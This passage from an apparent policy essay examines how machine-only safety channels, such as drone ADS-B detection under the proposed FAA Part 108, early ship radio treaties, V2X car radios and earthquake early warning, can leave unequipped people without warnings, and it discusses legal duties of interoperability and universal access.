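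The FAA also asked whether the devices could keep their users anonymous. ADS-B is unencrypted, and some pilots worry that the authorities could use it to enforce noise rules. US law already bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation based on ADS-B data alone, although it may use the data in an investigation that began for another reason. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Reopening Comment Period for UAS BVLOS* (2026) describes the alternative device as a more portable, shorter-range version of ADS-B that also provides anonymity. That would suit pilots who are willing to let drones detect their aircraft but don't want everyone to be able to identify its owner.

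A week after the FAA's notice, GAO reported that the FAA wants all airspace users, including drones, to share their location electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. This will require a new two-way technology because drones can't transmit on ADS-B. GAO found that the FAA had not set out who would develop the technology or what technical milestones they would have to meet. FAA officials said they had limited resources and had concentrated on Part 108 and on waivers. GAO recommended a plan with roles, costs and milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Department officials also told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

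The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final Part 108 rule. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final version since 10 July, and *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review the morning after the deadline. AUVSI called for the rule's publication, while AOPA had asked the FAA to issue a revised proposal first. The final right-of-way provisions may therefore differ from those proposed.

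### Compulsory transmitters in Europe and rebates in Britain

The European Union makes electronic visibility compulsory only in U-space, which is airspace that member countries can designate for drone traffic services. Since January 2023, crewed aircraft flying there have had to make themselves continuously visible to those services, unless they are under air traffic control. The EU accepts cheaper, lower-powered signals as well as ADS-B Out.

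A European pilot without a transmitter has to stay out of U-space. That is a real loss, especially if a country designates the valley where a gliding club flies as U-space, but the pilot can see the boundary on a map before taking off. Under the American proposal, the same pilot could fly almost anywhere outside the airspace where ADS-B Out is already compulsory, but would be less protected there because they would have to give way to drones in much of the airspace open to them.

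From 2020, a British government-funded scheme run by the Civil Aviation Authority refunded pilots half the price of a conspicuity device, up to £250. A vice president of Reliable Robotics, a company developing large uncrewed aircraft, suggested to AIN that American regulators could offer rebates too. His company has an interest in this, since its aircraft would carry ADS-B Out and small drones would have to give way to them.

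A rebate helps people who would buy a transmitter if it were cheaper, but not pilots who object to being tracked. It also can't help anyone until there is an approved device to buy.

### Moving the duty to give way

Part 108 would put pilots without transmitters at a greater disadvantage than unconnected road users. A cyclist who can't receive a braking warning misses its benefit but keeps the same rights on the road. Drones couldn't pick up a signal from a pilot without a transmitter. Across much of the low airspace, that pilot would also lose the right of way that existing rules provide and would have to give way to drones.

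That duty is only useful if whoever has it can detect the other aircraft. Suppose 1,000 crewed aircraft are each on a collision course with a small drone. If the aircraft are transmitting, the drones avoid 98% of them. If the aircraft are silent, drones with sensors avoid 80% and drones without sensors avoid none. In each case, the pilot has a 10% chance of seeing the drone and getting out of its way. Only the 10% figure has any basis in research, and it is too high for the smallest drones.

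With these numbers, there would be 18 collisions if the aircraft were transmitting, 180 if they were silent and the drones had sensors, and 900 if they were silent and the drones had none. Doubling the pilots' chance of seeing the drone would only reduce the 900 to 800, so telling pilots to give way achieves little. But restoring their legal right of way would achieve nothing if the drones still couldn't detect them, so AOPA also asks for drones to carry sensors in all airspace.

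Some drones flying today may be no better at detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position, since most waivers rely on ADS-B In. Part 108 would make such flights routine, and would mean that after a collision, the pilot of the aircraft that wasn't broadcasting could be the one who had broken the rule.

The FAA's approach gives pilots a reason to buy transmitters, and if nearly all of them did, there would be few non-transmitting aircraft for drones to hit. But this incentive, like the longer waits for human drivers at junctions, works only on people who can respond to it.

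### A balloonist, a paraglider and a failed device

A balloon pilot can climb or descend but has almost no control over direction. AIN reports that balloonists were prominent among the objectors, since they would have to yield to machines that manoeuvre far more quickly. Balloons commonly take off from fields, so the exception for airports and heliports would often not apply. One commenter called it unreasonable to base a requirement on technology that "does not yet exist". Until an approved portable device is on sale, a balloonist who takes off from a field has no practical way to regain right of way. Whether this counts as exclusion depends on whether drones could carry adequate sensors at a reasonable cost. Once a cheap device exists, a balloonist who turns it down is much like the driver who refuses a free receiver.

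Paragliders can turn, but they are slow and their pilots may not see a drone in time. In a 2022 letter to the FAA that GAO cites, the US Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association said that its members cannot give way to drones, which are hard to see and can be much faster and more agile. If a paraglider is flying at 10 metres per second towards a drone approaching at 30, a pilot who spots the drone 200 metres away has five seconds to avoid it. A small battery-powered transmitter could help a great deal, because the drone would avoid the paraglider and the pilot wouldn't need to see it. A pilot without one would have a duty to give way that they often couldn't carry out.

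The hardest case is a pilot who has bought a transmitter and switched it on, but doesn't know that it has failed. Right of way under the proposal depends on whether the aircraft is broadcasting, so when the battery died, the duty to give way would pass to the pilot, who would still expect drones to move. In the countryside, a drone with only a receiver would carry straight on, and this pilot might be in more danger than one who had never owned a transmitter and knew to keep a careful lookout.

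A warning light would alert the pilot to a flat battery. It might not reveal that the cockpit was blocking the signal, or that there was a hill between the aircraft and the drone. The device would then be working and the pilot would still have right of way, but the drone wouldn't receive the signal. FAA officials told GAO that a second sensor on the drone would help if an aircraft's ADS-B failed or if someone was jamming GPS. The drone could also acknowledge each signal, so that the pilot knew it had arrived, but that would need the two-way link for which GAO found no detailed plan.

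## Laws that make separate systems talk to each other

A balloonist's transmitter is worth buying only if every drone nearby can read its signal, whoever made the drone. A law can require this, and the result is usually called mandated interoperability. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal to put safety radios in American cars, defined interoperability as the ability of each equipped vehicle to exchange messages with all the others.

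A law that makes separate systems communicate can impose three duties: to carry the equipment, to exchange messages with any maker's equipment, and to give distress calls priority. A ship with no radio breaches only the first duty. An operator who ignores ships with a rival maker's radio breaches the second, and one who finishes sending a passenger's personal message before answering a distress call breaches the third. Lawmakers have often imposed one of these duties without the others, and ship radio is the oldest example.

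### Marconi's closed stations

In 1901 the New York Herald arranged for a lightship off Nantucket to carry Marconi radio equipment, so that ships approaching New York could send and receive messages. The Marconi Company's operators ran the station and, except in emergencies, would not communicate with any ship that used another maker's radio.

In March 1902 the German liner *Deutschland* set out across the Atlantic carrying Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother. The ship had a German Slaby-Arco radio. The prince tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a telegram thanking him for his hospitality, but the Nantucket station refused to take it. The Marconi station at the Lizard, in Cornwall, later refused the ship too.

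The company had two arguments for its policy. It believed that every other radio system infringed Guglielmo Marconi's patents, and it objected to competitors benefiting from coastal stations it had built at great expense. The second argument has some force. Shipowners had good reason to choose the radio that could reach the most stations, and those sales helped justify building more. If any maker's customers could use the stations, the company would have less reason to build them.

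Competitors replied that their systems did not infringe the patents, and that British and Italian government policy had given Marconi a practical monopoly on shore stations. The patent argument was also a poor reason for refusing messages, because the refusals affected passengers and crews, and a court could stop a rival from selling infringing radios.

Nobody on the *Deutschland* was in danger, and the station would have answered a distress call. The exception for emergencies suggests that the equipment could communicate and that only the company's policy prevented it. But the policy let the station ignore a captain who wanted to know about ice or fog ahead, because he was not yet in distress.

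Germany responded by calling a conference in Berlin in 1903. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reprints the final protocol, in which seven delegations proposed that coast stations should handle telegrams from ships whatever system the ships used. Stations would also give priority to calls for help "unless practically impossible". Britain reserved its position on the duty to serve every system. Italy would accept it only if all the systems had a guaranteed standard of range and reliability, and said it had promised Marconi to keep the details of his installations secret. The demand for reliability was reasonable, since faults in any system could affect the stations required to accept its messages.

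### The conventions of 1906 and 1912

Delegates from 27 countries signed a full convention on wireless telegraphy in Berlin on 3 November 1906. It did not require ships to carry radios, but Article 3 required coast stations and ships that had them to exchange telegrams "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system", according to the translation in the Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). Article 9 required stations to give absolute priority to distress calls from ships. This duty also applied to naval and military stations, which were exempt from the duty to exchange telegrams.

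The convention partly addressed Marconi's complaint about cost. The coast station would charge by the word, at a rate that paid it fairly for the work, up to a maximum. Marconi's stations could therefore earn money from ships with rival radios, although the company would lose the sales advantage of a closed network.

*Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) gives the American delegation's view of the negotiations. Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that barred them from exchanging messages with other systems. Opponents of Article 3 argued that different systems could not communicate effectively. The Americans answered that their navy used eight systems on its ships and at its coastal stations and was entirely satisfied. The conference adopted the article unchanged, but allowed a government to exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same region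 that served everybody. Eighteen countries declared at once that they would not use the exemption.

Communication between ships caused a fiercer dispute. According to Tower, the chief British delegate told the Americans that his side "would fight us tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept a duty limited to messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested limiting it to messages about navigation. The Americans refused any limit and won the vote. Tower was reporting his own side's victory to his superiors, but the treaty itself shows that the victory was limited. To keep Britain from walking out, the conference moved the ship-to-ship duty into a separate agreement. Twenty-one countries signed it, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not.

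Italy also declared that it could not ratify the main convention until its Marconi contracts expired or it had negotiated an earlier date. Britain ratified on 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect (*International Radiotelegraphic Convention*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1909).

Britain's offer resembles a rule someone might propose today for machine-only channels, under which operators share safety messages and keep everything else private. The rule is attractive because it would leave most of an operator's business alone. However, somebody has to decide which messages count. For example, a report of ice ahead fits Germany's wording better than Britain's. An operator who normally ignores rival ships may also miss the start of an urgent message from one of them. A general duty to exchange messages avoids both problems but costs the network's owner more.

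The next conference met in London in 1912, shortly after the *Titanic* sank. Nobody objected to compulsory exchange any longer, and the Marconi Company announced it had dropped its policy. The new Article 3 (*International Radiotelegraph Convention*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1913) obliged ships to exchange messages with each other as well as with the coast. Stations now had to accept distress calls "whencesoever they may come", while the 1906 text had mentioned only calls from ships.

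A distress call also needs someone to hear it, so the delegates required certain ships to keep a continuous radio watch and some others to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour. Eleven years after the Nantucket station was set up, a ship with a radio had the right to reach any maker's station. The delegates also wanted certain classes of ship to carry a radio, but the conference had no power to require this and could only urge governments to do so.

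### Incompatible by nature or by design

Both conventions made one important exception to the duty to exchange. To avoid holding back scientific progress, they permitted a system that could not communicate with others, provided that this came from the nature of the system and not from "devices adopted for the sole purpose of preventing intercommunication", in the 1906 wording. The exception was in a protocol at the end of the 1906 convention, and the 1912 delegates moved it into Article 3.

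The treaties dealt with one radio station refusing another, so applying this test to machines and bystanders is an analogy, but it still sorts machine-only channels quite well. Cars that update one another every tenth of a second would pass, because the frequency that makes the messages useful also makes them too fast for people to follow. Signals that software agents develop by trial and error would also pass, if nobody trained the agents to be obscure.

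An encrypted channel might fail the treaty's test. Suppose a fleet operator encrypts its ice warnings so that only its own cars and paying subscribers can read them. Ice warnings don't need to be secret, so the channel fails if the operator's only aim is to keep out rivals and bystanders. But the operator may say that encryption also prevents forgery or hides its customers' movements. Because the treaty's wording is "sole purpose", one genuine second reason would be enough for the channel to pass.

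A stricter test would ask whether the operator could serve that second purpose and still leave the warning readable. An operator trying to prevent forgery usually could. In 2017, NHTSA proposed that each car sign its messages digitally. A signature lets the receiver check that a message came from a certified device and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't hide the contents. Privacy is a better justification for hiding them, because a determined observer might still follow a car by its broadcasts even if they left out names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers, as NHTSA proposed.

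Passing the test only means that an operator may run a closed channel. A channel that is too fast for people gives a cyclist no more warning than one that an operator has locked. The treaties' Article 7 may be a better model for protecting the cyclist. It let governments permit secret equipment at a station in addition to the published installation it used for ordinary traffic. By analogy, machines could keep a fast private channel as long as they also sent a slower warning that others could use.

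### The American mandate

A ship's radio was useful as soon as one station on the coast could answer it, but a car's safety radio does almost nothing until other cars have one too. NHTSA (2014) concluded that no single manufacturer would have a reason to build cars with these radios when no other cars had them.

NHTSA's 2017 proposal therefore would have required every new light vehicle to carry a radio and to send and receive basic safety messages by DSRC, a short-range radio standard. Carmakers could have used a different radio if it could also communicate with DSRC radios. NHTSA considered a milder rule, close to the duty in the 1906 convention, under which only carmakers that chose to fit the radios would have to follow the common standard. The agency rejected that rule because it expected too few cars to have the radios.

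The benefit estimates covered two warnings, one about traffic crossing at a junction and one about oncoming traffic when turning left. For 2051, the 30th year of the mandate, NHTSA projected:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 424,901 | 594,569 |
| Lives saved | 955 | 1,321 |
| Value of the benefits | $53 billion | $71 billion |
| Total cost | $2.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
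| Cost per new vehicle | $135 | $301 |

Even using the highest cost and lowest benefit estimates, the mandate would have returned more than ten dollars for each dollar spent that year. It would have prevented roughly 8% to 11% of crashes and 3% to 4% of deaths, relative to the 5.5 million police-reported crashes and 33,020 deaths a year that NHTSA counted for 2010 to 2013. Those shares are far below the 80% upper limit that the Department of Transportation once published, partly because they include only two of the possible warnings.

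The proposal did not require either warning, so a car could have complied by exchanging messages without ever alerting its driver. NHTSA expected carmakers to add the warnings voluntarily because they would cost very little once the radio was in place.

The benefits would also have come late, with their cumulative total overtaking the costs between 2029 and 2032. Cars last a long time, so a rule for new cars takes years to cover most of the cars on the road. If a fifteenth of all cars were replaced each year, a third would have the radio after five years, and two cars chosen at random would have an 11% chance of being able to exchange a warning. After ten years, that chance would be 44%.

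NHTSA received 492 comments. Most organisations supported a mandate, while most individuals worried about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio spectrum, did more damage to the proposed mandate than these worries did when, in November 2020, it gave 45 of the 75 megahertz set aside for road communications to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It wanted the remaining road services to switch from DSRC to C-V2X, a newer standard based on mobile phone technology that lets cars communicate directly without a phone mast. The FCC (2024) later set the technical rules for C-V2X.

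NHTSA had based all its technical requirements on DSRC. It withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023. In the Federal Register, it said that it could not reasonably revise the rule after these changes, but that it still thought the technology had tremendous promise.

Mobility Engineering's *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum* argues that if carmakers had fitted the radios widely, there might have been millions of connected vehicles on the road and a much stronger case for keeping the spectrum. It also criticises NHTSA for failing to move the mandate forward. Both criticisms fit what NHTSA predicted in 2014. Each carmaker had reason to wait for the others, and while they waited, the band stayed nearly empty and other industries wanted it.

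The delegates in 1906 could write a rule that applied to every radio system because, as the American navy had found, the systems could already communicate with each other. A DSRC receiver, by contrast, can't read C-V2X messages, so lawmakers have to choose one standard for cars or require cars to carry two radios. The standard then has to last about as long as the cars do.

Early adopters bore the cost of the change. GAO (2022) found that transport agencies in 38 states held licences for connected-vehicle technology and that the federal government had awarded over $800 million in research grants, but that few carmakers had produced vehicles that could exchange safety messages. The FCC (2025) notice requires roadside DSRC units to stop operating on 14 December 2026. Their owners get no compensation, according to 5GAA (2025), an industry association, and this may make cities slower to volunteer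 for similar programmes.

### Where the radios are now

American carmakers are not required to install V2X radios. The Department of Transportation has instead published a *National V2X Deployment Plan*, and RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reports nearly $60 million in federal grants for deployment in several states. A forecast in Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* predicts that only 16% of vehicles built in North America in 2030 will have the radios, and attributes this to the lack of a mandate and the smaller band.

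Volkswagen chose to build what is probably Europe's largest group of equipped cars, 2.3 million of them. A Chinese business reporter, 范 (2026), writes in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* ("Will future vehicles be required to have C-V2X?") that Europe used to support only DSRC but now accepts either technology. Audi, BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen have all chosen C-V2X as the next step. New cars in Europe could then be unable to receive warnings from older ones unless they carry both radios, which would be a milder form of the American problem.

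China has gone furthest in building the roadside equipment. By early 2026 it had more than 11,000 intelligent roadside units, and 20 cities were running pilot schemes, but few cars can use the units. 范 reports that carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X radios in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the total. If two cars sold in those six months met at random, the chance that both had the radio would be about 1 in 600.

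The standards for C-V2X in China were only recommendations, and carmakers did not want to pay for safety equipment that buyers can't see. An executive at a company that sells the equipment told 范 that some carmakers think a big screen does more for sales. Driver assistance, which buyers do notice, has spread much faster. Xinhua's *China cultivates robust ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70.5% of new passenger cars had systems that can steer and control speed under a driver's supervision.

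Chinese officials now seem to have reached the same conclusion NHTSA did in 2014. A draft national standard published in July 2026 would require the radios in all new commercial buses, lorries and tractor units, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work had begun on a compulsory standard for vehicles more widely. According to the same article, India plans to require C-V2X in all motor vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028. That would cover motorcyclists, whom the American proposal for light vehicles left out.

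### People with nothing to connect

Requiring systems to exchange messages makes existing equipment more useful. Suppose 20% of cars have safety radios, split evenly between two makers whose systems can't communicate. Two cars chosen at random could exchange a warning 2% of the time. A law requiring the two systems to communicate would raise this to 4% with the same number of radios.

For the other 80% of drivers, the model of chance meetings predicts no change, because joining the two systems only affects meetings between machines.

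The law could help people without radios if it also required cars to share what their sensors detect. In the earlier crossing example, five cars can see a pedestrian whom an approaching driver cannot. A report would reach the approaching car about 8% of the time with two separate systems and about 13% of the time with the systems joined.

A law requiring equipment connects more people, but only as fast as they replace what they own. NHTSA would have set performance standards for devices that owners could add to older cars, without requiring anyone to add one. Drivers of older cars would have had to buy a device or wait for used connected cars to become cheap. Pedestrians have no vehicle to fit with a radio. The *National V2X Deployment Plan* includes pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people among those who could exchange messages with vehicles, but they would also need a device.

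Lawmakers can protect people who carry no equipment by regulating the vehicles that might hit them. An American rule issued in 2024 requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, using the car's own sensors. The rule gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, saying the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

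## Getting warnings from machines to the public

Automatic braking can protect a pedestrian without warning them, because it stops the car that endangers them. Nobody can stop an earthquake, so people need to either receive the warning or be in a train or lift that acts on it for them.

Japan and the United States each send the same earthquake data to automated equipment and to people, and in both countries the equipment got it first. Most of that equipment is simple controllers rather than AI agents, so the comparison with machine-only channels is an analogy. The analogy is useful because the danger is physical and the responsible agencies have published many of their reasons for making the public wait.

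### Two waves and the seconds between them

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. The primary wave travels at about 7 kilometres per second. The secondary wave, which causes most of the damage, travels at about 4 kilometres per second, according to Web Japan's *Earthquake Early-Warning System* (2007). Sensors near the source detect the primary wave, and computers estimate how strongly each place will shake. The alert then travels by cable and radio, far faster than either wave.

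Suppose an earthquake starts 20 kilometres from the nearest sensor. The primary wave reaches the sensor in about 3 seconds. *Strategy for Taking Full Advantage of Earthquake Early Warning System* (Meguro, 2008) reports that Japan's computers needed about 4 more seconds to work out the earthquake's location and size. In those 7 seconds, the secondary wave, which brings the strong shaking, has travelled 28 kilometres, so anyone closer than that feels it before an alert can be sent. Meguro puts this limit at around 30 kilometres. In a town 76 kilometres away, the strong shaking starts after 19 seconds, 12 seconds after the alert goes out.

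The people nearest an earthquake's source usually face the worst shaking and get the least warning. Those whom no available system could reach in time aren't strictly excluded. But more sensors would shrink the area without warning, so some people there get none because of a decision about cost. The US Geological Survey's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan for the Expansion of the ShakeAlert* (2025) estimates that a system covering 90% of Alaska's population would cost about $66 million to build, or roughly $100 per resident covered, and $12 million a year to run. The remaining 10% are spread over a much larger area and would cost more per person to reach.

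### Japan's fourteen-month wait

The Japan Meteorological Agency began trials of its earthquake early warning service in February 2004. It opened the service to specialist users on 1 August 2006 and to the public on 1 October 2007. The agency's *「緊急地震速報の本運用開始に係る検討会」最終報告* (2007), the final report of an expert panel on starting full operation, gives the reasons for the gap.

The panel recommended early access for organisations that could use alerts without causing confusion. By December 2006, 284 organisations had completed the formalities, including 70 manufacturers and nine railways. They could stop trains, lifts and production lines automatically, and alert trained staff, such as surgeons who might need to pause an operation or builders working at height.

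In the panel's examples, protected and unprotected people could be in the same building or on the same railway. A department store's lift could stop at the nearest floor, but the store could not announce why. The store could alert its managers and emergency staff, but not its sales assistants, who were likely to be talking to customers. The manager of a block of flats could have the gas shut off automatically, but could not sound a voice alert in each flat. A train driver could act on a warning that the railway could not announce to people on the platform.

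Early users were not supposed to pass alerts on to anyone else until the public launch. Many of their buildings already had a receiver and a loudspeaker, so the main barrier to sharing alerts was the lack of permission.

One public comment shows how hard it was to separate specialists from everyone else. In the Japan Meteorological Agency's *「緊急地震速報の本運用開始に係る検討会」中間報告（案）の意見募集に対して寄せられたご意見及びそれに対する対応* (2006), a collection of public comments on the panel's draft, a volunteer firefighter in Iwate asked for early access for crews who close river floodgates. The crews had a specialist's job, but they spent the day scattered across ordinary workplaces and wanted the alert on their mobile phones.

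### Why the agency waited

The panel mainly feared that people in a crowded building would rush for the exits and crush one another. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *「緊急地震速報の本運用開始に係る検討会」中間報告の概要* (2006), a summary of the interim report, also mentions drivers braking suddenly.

There was some evidence for the second fear. In a broadcasters' survey of 1,325 people, included in the final report, 29.6% said they would brake and stop as quickly as possible if they received an alert on a motorway. The panel advised drivers to switch on their hazard lights and slow down gently, because the driver behind might not have heard the alert. A warning that reaches only some drivers can therefore shift harm onto others, or back onto the driver who heard it. Only 23.6% of respondents knew both the name of the system and what it did, while 31.5% thought it predicted earthquakes before they happened.

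The panel asked for about six months of publicity after its final report in March 2007. It also considered restricting the alerts to selected recipients, but concluded that this should be a last resort. It thought the risk of confusion came mostly from people's unfamiliarity with the alerts, and that people would become familiar with them by receiving them. That reasoning supports a short delay for training much better than a long one, because a delay also postpones this familiarity.

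Trials had already shown that training worked. In one school, children at first took more than 20 seconds to get under their desks, but only about 5 with practice. Offices and schools reported that they could use the alerts without confusion if they prepared people first. Results in homes were more mixed, and some people who received an alert did nothing.

A damaging earthquake struck Niigata on 16 July 2007, during the six months of publicity and 11 weeks before the public service began. 齋藤 (2007), in *緊急地震速報の提供開始* ("The start of earthquake early warning"), reports that the system issued its first alert 3.8 seconds after a sensor detected the earthquake. That was too late for Kashiwazaki and Kariwa, near the source. In Iizuna, which shook just as hard on Japan's intensity scale, the alert could have arrived about 20 seconds before the strong shaking.

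Specialist and trial users, by contrast, received warnings early enough to act on them. Railways around Tokyo had 30 to 60 seconds' notice and stopped their trains, according to Web Japan. A hospital in Tachikawa had 52 seconds, enough to stop its lifts and make an announcement throughout the building. 齋藤, an official at the agency, points out that the reported uses were outside the damaged area, so they don't prove that the alerts prevented any harm. For the same reason, they can't show how much the people of Iizuna lost by waiting.

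### Sixteen hundred alerts and nine

Doi's *Development of Earthquake Early Warning* reports that the Japan Meteorological Agency had issued more than 1,600 alerts to specialist users and nine to the public by December 2008. The specialist count started 14 months earlier, but most of the difference comes from their different thresholds. The specialist figure covers earthquakes with an estimated intensity of 3 or more on Japan's scale, which most people indoors would feel. The public threshold is "5 lower", at which dishes and books may fall from shelves. The public therefore missed far fewer useful warnings than the totals suggest.

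The agency also waits for a second sensor to detect the earthquake before it alerts the public. Specialists can act on the first sensor's reading, which is faster but less reliable. Between August and November 2006, the system issued alerts for 280 events, and two were false alarms caused by lightning. Each was based on a single sensor's reading, and one predicted shaking strong enough to meet the public threshold. No false alarm of this kind had come from two or more sensors.

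Specialists receive repeated updates that estimate how strong the shaking will be and when it will arrive. The public normally gets one message, which names the areas that should expect strong shaking but gives no countdown. The panel thought ordinary users couldn't realistically choose between several updates in a few seconds. It also considered the arrival times too inaccurate to publish.

Meguro accepts those choices for the launch but argues that the public system should eventually work like the specialist one. A countdown would help someone decide whether they have time to turn off a stove before getting under a table. A phone app could calculate the countdown for the user's location, although a wrong one might be worse than none if it persuaded someone to keep moving.

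### The American rollout

The American system, ShakeAlert, covers California, Oregon and Washington. *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Warning* (Given, 2021) reports that San Francisco's BART trains began slowing down in response to a test version in August 2012. In October 2018, the US Geological Survey opened the system to licensed partners for automated actions and for alerts to staff in limited settings. Public alerts began across California in October 2019, in Oregon in March 2021 and in Washington that May. BART passengers therefore had some protection seven years before California's public alerts began.

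The American delay had more to do with engineering and money than with panic. The Geological Survey needed more sensors, and it has no network of its own to alert millions of people. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues write in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* that a low rate of false alerts is necessary for building trust among partners and the public.

As in Japan, machines can receive alerts about smaller earthquakes. The American thresholds combine the earthquake's magnitude, which measures its size at the source, with the shaking expected in each place. The shaking is rated on the Modified Mercalli scale, where 3 is weak, 4 is light and 6 is strong.

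| Route | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine to machine | 4.0 | Varies by use | As little as 1 second |
| MyShake phone app | 4.5 | 3 | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | 4 | 4 seconds to tens of seconds |

Wireless Emergency Alerts are government messages that American phones receive without an app. Their delivery time in the table comes from a 2019 test, so it may have improved since. Up to a quarter of phones may never receive the alert, according to Given. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that television, radio and social media have so far been too slow to help. In Japanese tests before the public launch, municipal loudspeakers took from a few seconds to about 20 seconds.

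Whether a phone gets the fastest alerts depends on its software. Android phones have Google's earthquake alerts built in, while iPhone users have to download and activate an app. About half of the phones on the West Coast run Android. When a magnitude 5.2 earthquake hit Kern County, California, in August 2024, 4.9 million alerts went to Android phones and 517,354 to iPhones with the MyShake app. MyShake is free and uses the same data, so most of that gap probably comes from the default setting. The Volkswagen warning system also stays off until the owner turns it on in a menu.

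ShakeAlert has also missed earthquakes. The Congressional Research Service reports that 53 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 occurred in the alert area between October 2019 and September 2023, and that ShakeAlert sent public alerts for 41 of them. It put seven of the other 12 in the wrong place and underestimated the size of the remaining five. The miss rate was about 23%, compared with a target of 10% or less. Some of the missed earthquakes were offshore or at the edge of the sensor network.

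Large earthquakes matter more, and there have been few to learn from. In the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019, only 25% to 30% of the recorded sites with strong shaking could have received a usable warning. No site with very strong shaking could have received one, even with instant delivery. The Geological Survey then overhauled the software, and the new version went live in March 2024. McGuire and colleagues replayed recordings of large earthquakes through it and found that usable warnings were possible at many of the harder-hit sites. These tests left out the time sensor data take to reach the computers and the time needed to deliver the alert. They suggest allowing at least 2 seconds, and typically about 5, for the two delays combined.

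### What twelve seconds are worth

The alert goes out 12 seconds before the strong shaking reaches the town 76 kilometres from the source. The table shows how much of that time is left when the alert arrives by different routes.

| | Train controller | Faster phone | Slower phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left | 11 seconds | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |
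| Possible response | Brake for 11 seconds | Get under a table, with practice | Crouch and protect the head |

Suppose the train is travelling at 108 km/h and slows by 1 metre per second every second. After 11 seconds it is travelling at about 68 km/h. It then has only 40% of its original kinetic energy, which makes a derailment less destructive. A train that was initially travelling at less than about 40 km/h would have stopped by then.

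If a driver had to notice the alert and took 3 seconds to start braking, the first train would still be doing 79 km/h when the shaking began. Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, removed that delay. Its system initially alerted drivers on one line, who then had to slow the train themselves. From May 2022, the trains slowed or stopped automatically, according to *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems*, a case study from California's emergency services office (Cal OES). Passengers benefit even if they don't have phones. The project cost $4.97 million.

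People need longer to act on a warning. The standard American earthquake advice is to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on, which McGuire and colleagues expect to take 5 to 15 seconds. With 7 seconds left, a person who has practised can probably do it, but someone who first looks round to see what others are doing probably can't. With 2 seconds left, almost nobody could reach a table across the room, but people could still step back from a window or grab a handrail.

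Delivery time also affects who gets a warning at all. The secondary wave travels another 4 kilometres for every second an alert is in transit. In this example, a train controller gets a warning if it is more than 32 kilometres from the source, while the slower phone must be more than 68 kilometres away. Between those distances, trains start braking before the strong shaking arrives, but people with slower phones feel the earthquake before they get an alert. Those people are excluded to the extent that a faster route could reach them at reasonable cost and, judging by the apps, one often could.

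### Universal access in European law

Universal access means that a service reaches everyone who needs it, whatever their equipment, income, language or disability. In European law on traffic hazards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 886/2013* (2013) comes closest to this. It covers "road safety-related minimum universal traffic information", has applied since October 2013, and is listed as in force in the EU's legal database.

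The regulation lists eight kinds of hazard:

- a temporarily slippery road
- animals, people, obstacles or debris on the road
- an accident area that nobody has secured
- short-term roadworks
- reduced visibility
- a driver going the wrong way
- a blocked road that nobody is managing
- exceptional weather.

Public and private road operators and service providers must collect data on these hazards and share it in a standard machine-readable format. Each country runs a national access point where other organisations can obtain the data without discrimination. Operators, service providers and broadcasters must then get the information to as many affected drivers as they can, ahead of any other traffic news and free where possible.

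The European regulation goes further than the conventions on ship radio, which required stations to exchange messages but did not require ships to carry radios. It also covers the delivery of warnings from machines to people. A company that collected ice warnings for its own navigation customers would have to share the data with competitors, and a radio station could then read the warnings out to someone driving a twenty-year-old car.

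The regulation is narrower than the word "universal" suggests, though. It defines an end user as a driver, so it creates no duty to inform a cyclist or pedestrian. It applies only to sections of the main European road network that governments designate, and it leaves out urban areas. "Free of charge" means no extra cost at the point of use, so people may still have to pay for a receiver or a phone contract. The list also omits hard braking, and a warning that expires after two seconds would be of little use after passing through a national access point.

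### The duty to warn of threats to life

Human rights law puts a broader duty on governments. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to life, protected by Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, can require the authorities to warn people of a known danger. In a 2004 judgment against Turkey over a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed people living nearby, the Court stressed the public's right to information about such risks.

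Its 2008 judgment in Budayeva v. Russia is closer to the earthquake case. Mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. A state research institute had asked officials to set up observation posts in the mountains so that someone could warn residents, but the officials never did. The Court found a violation of the right to life. It also said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, which is much like the "reasonable cost" limit in the definition of exclusion.

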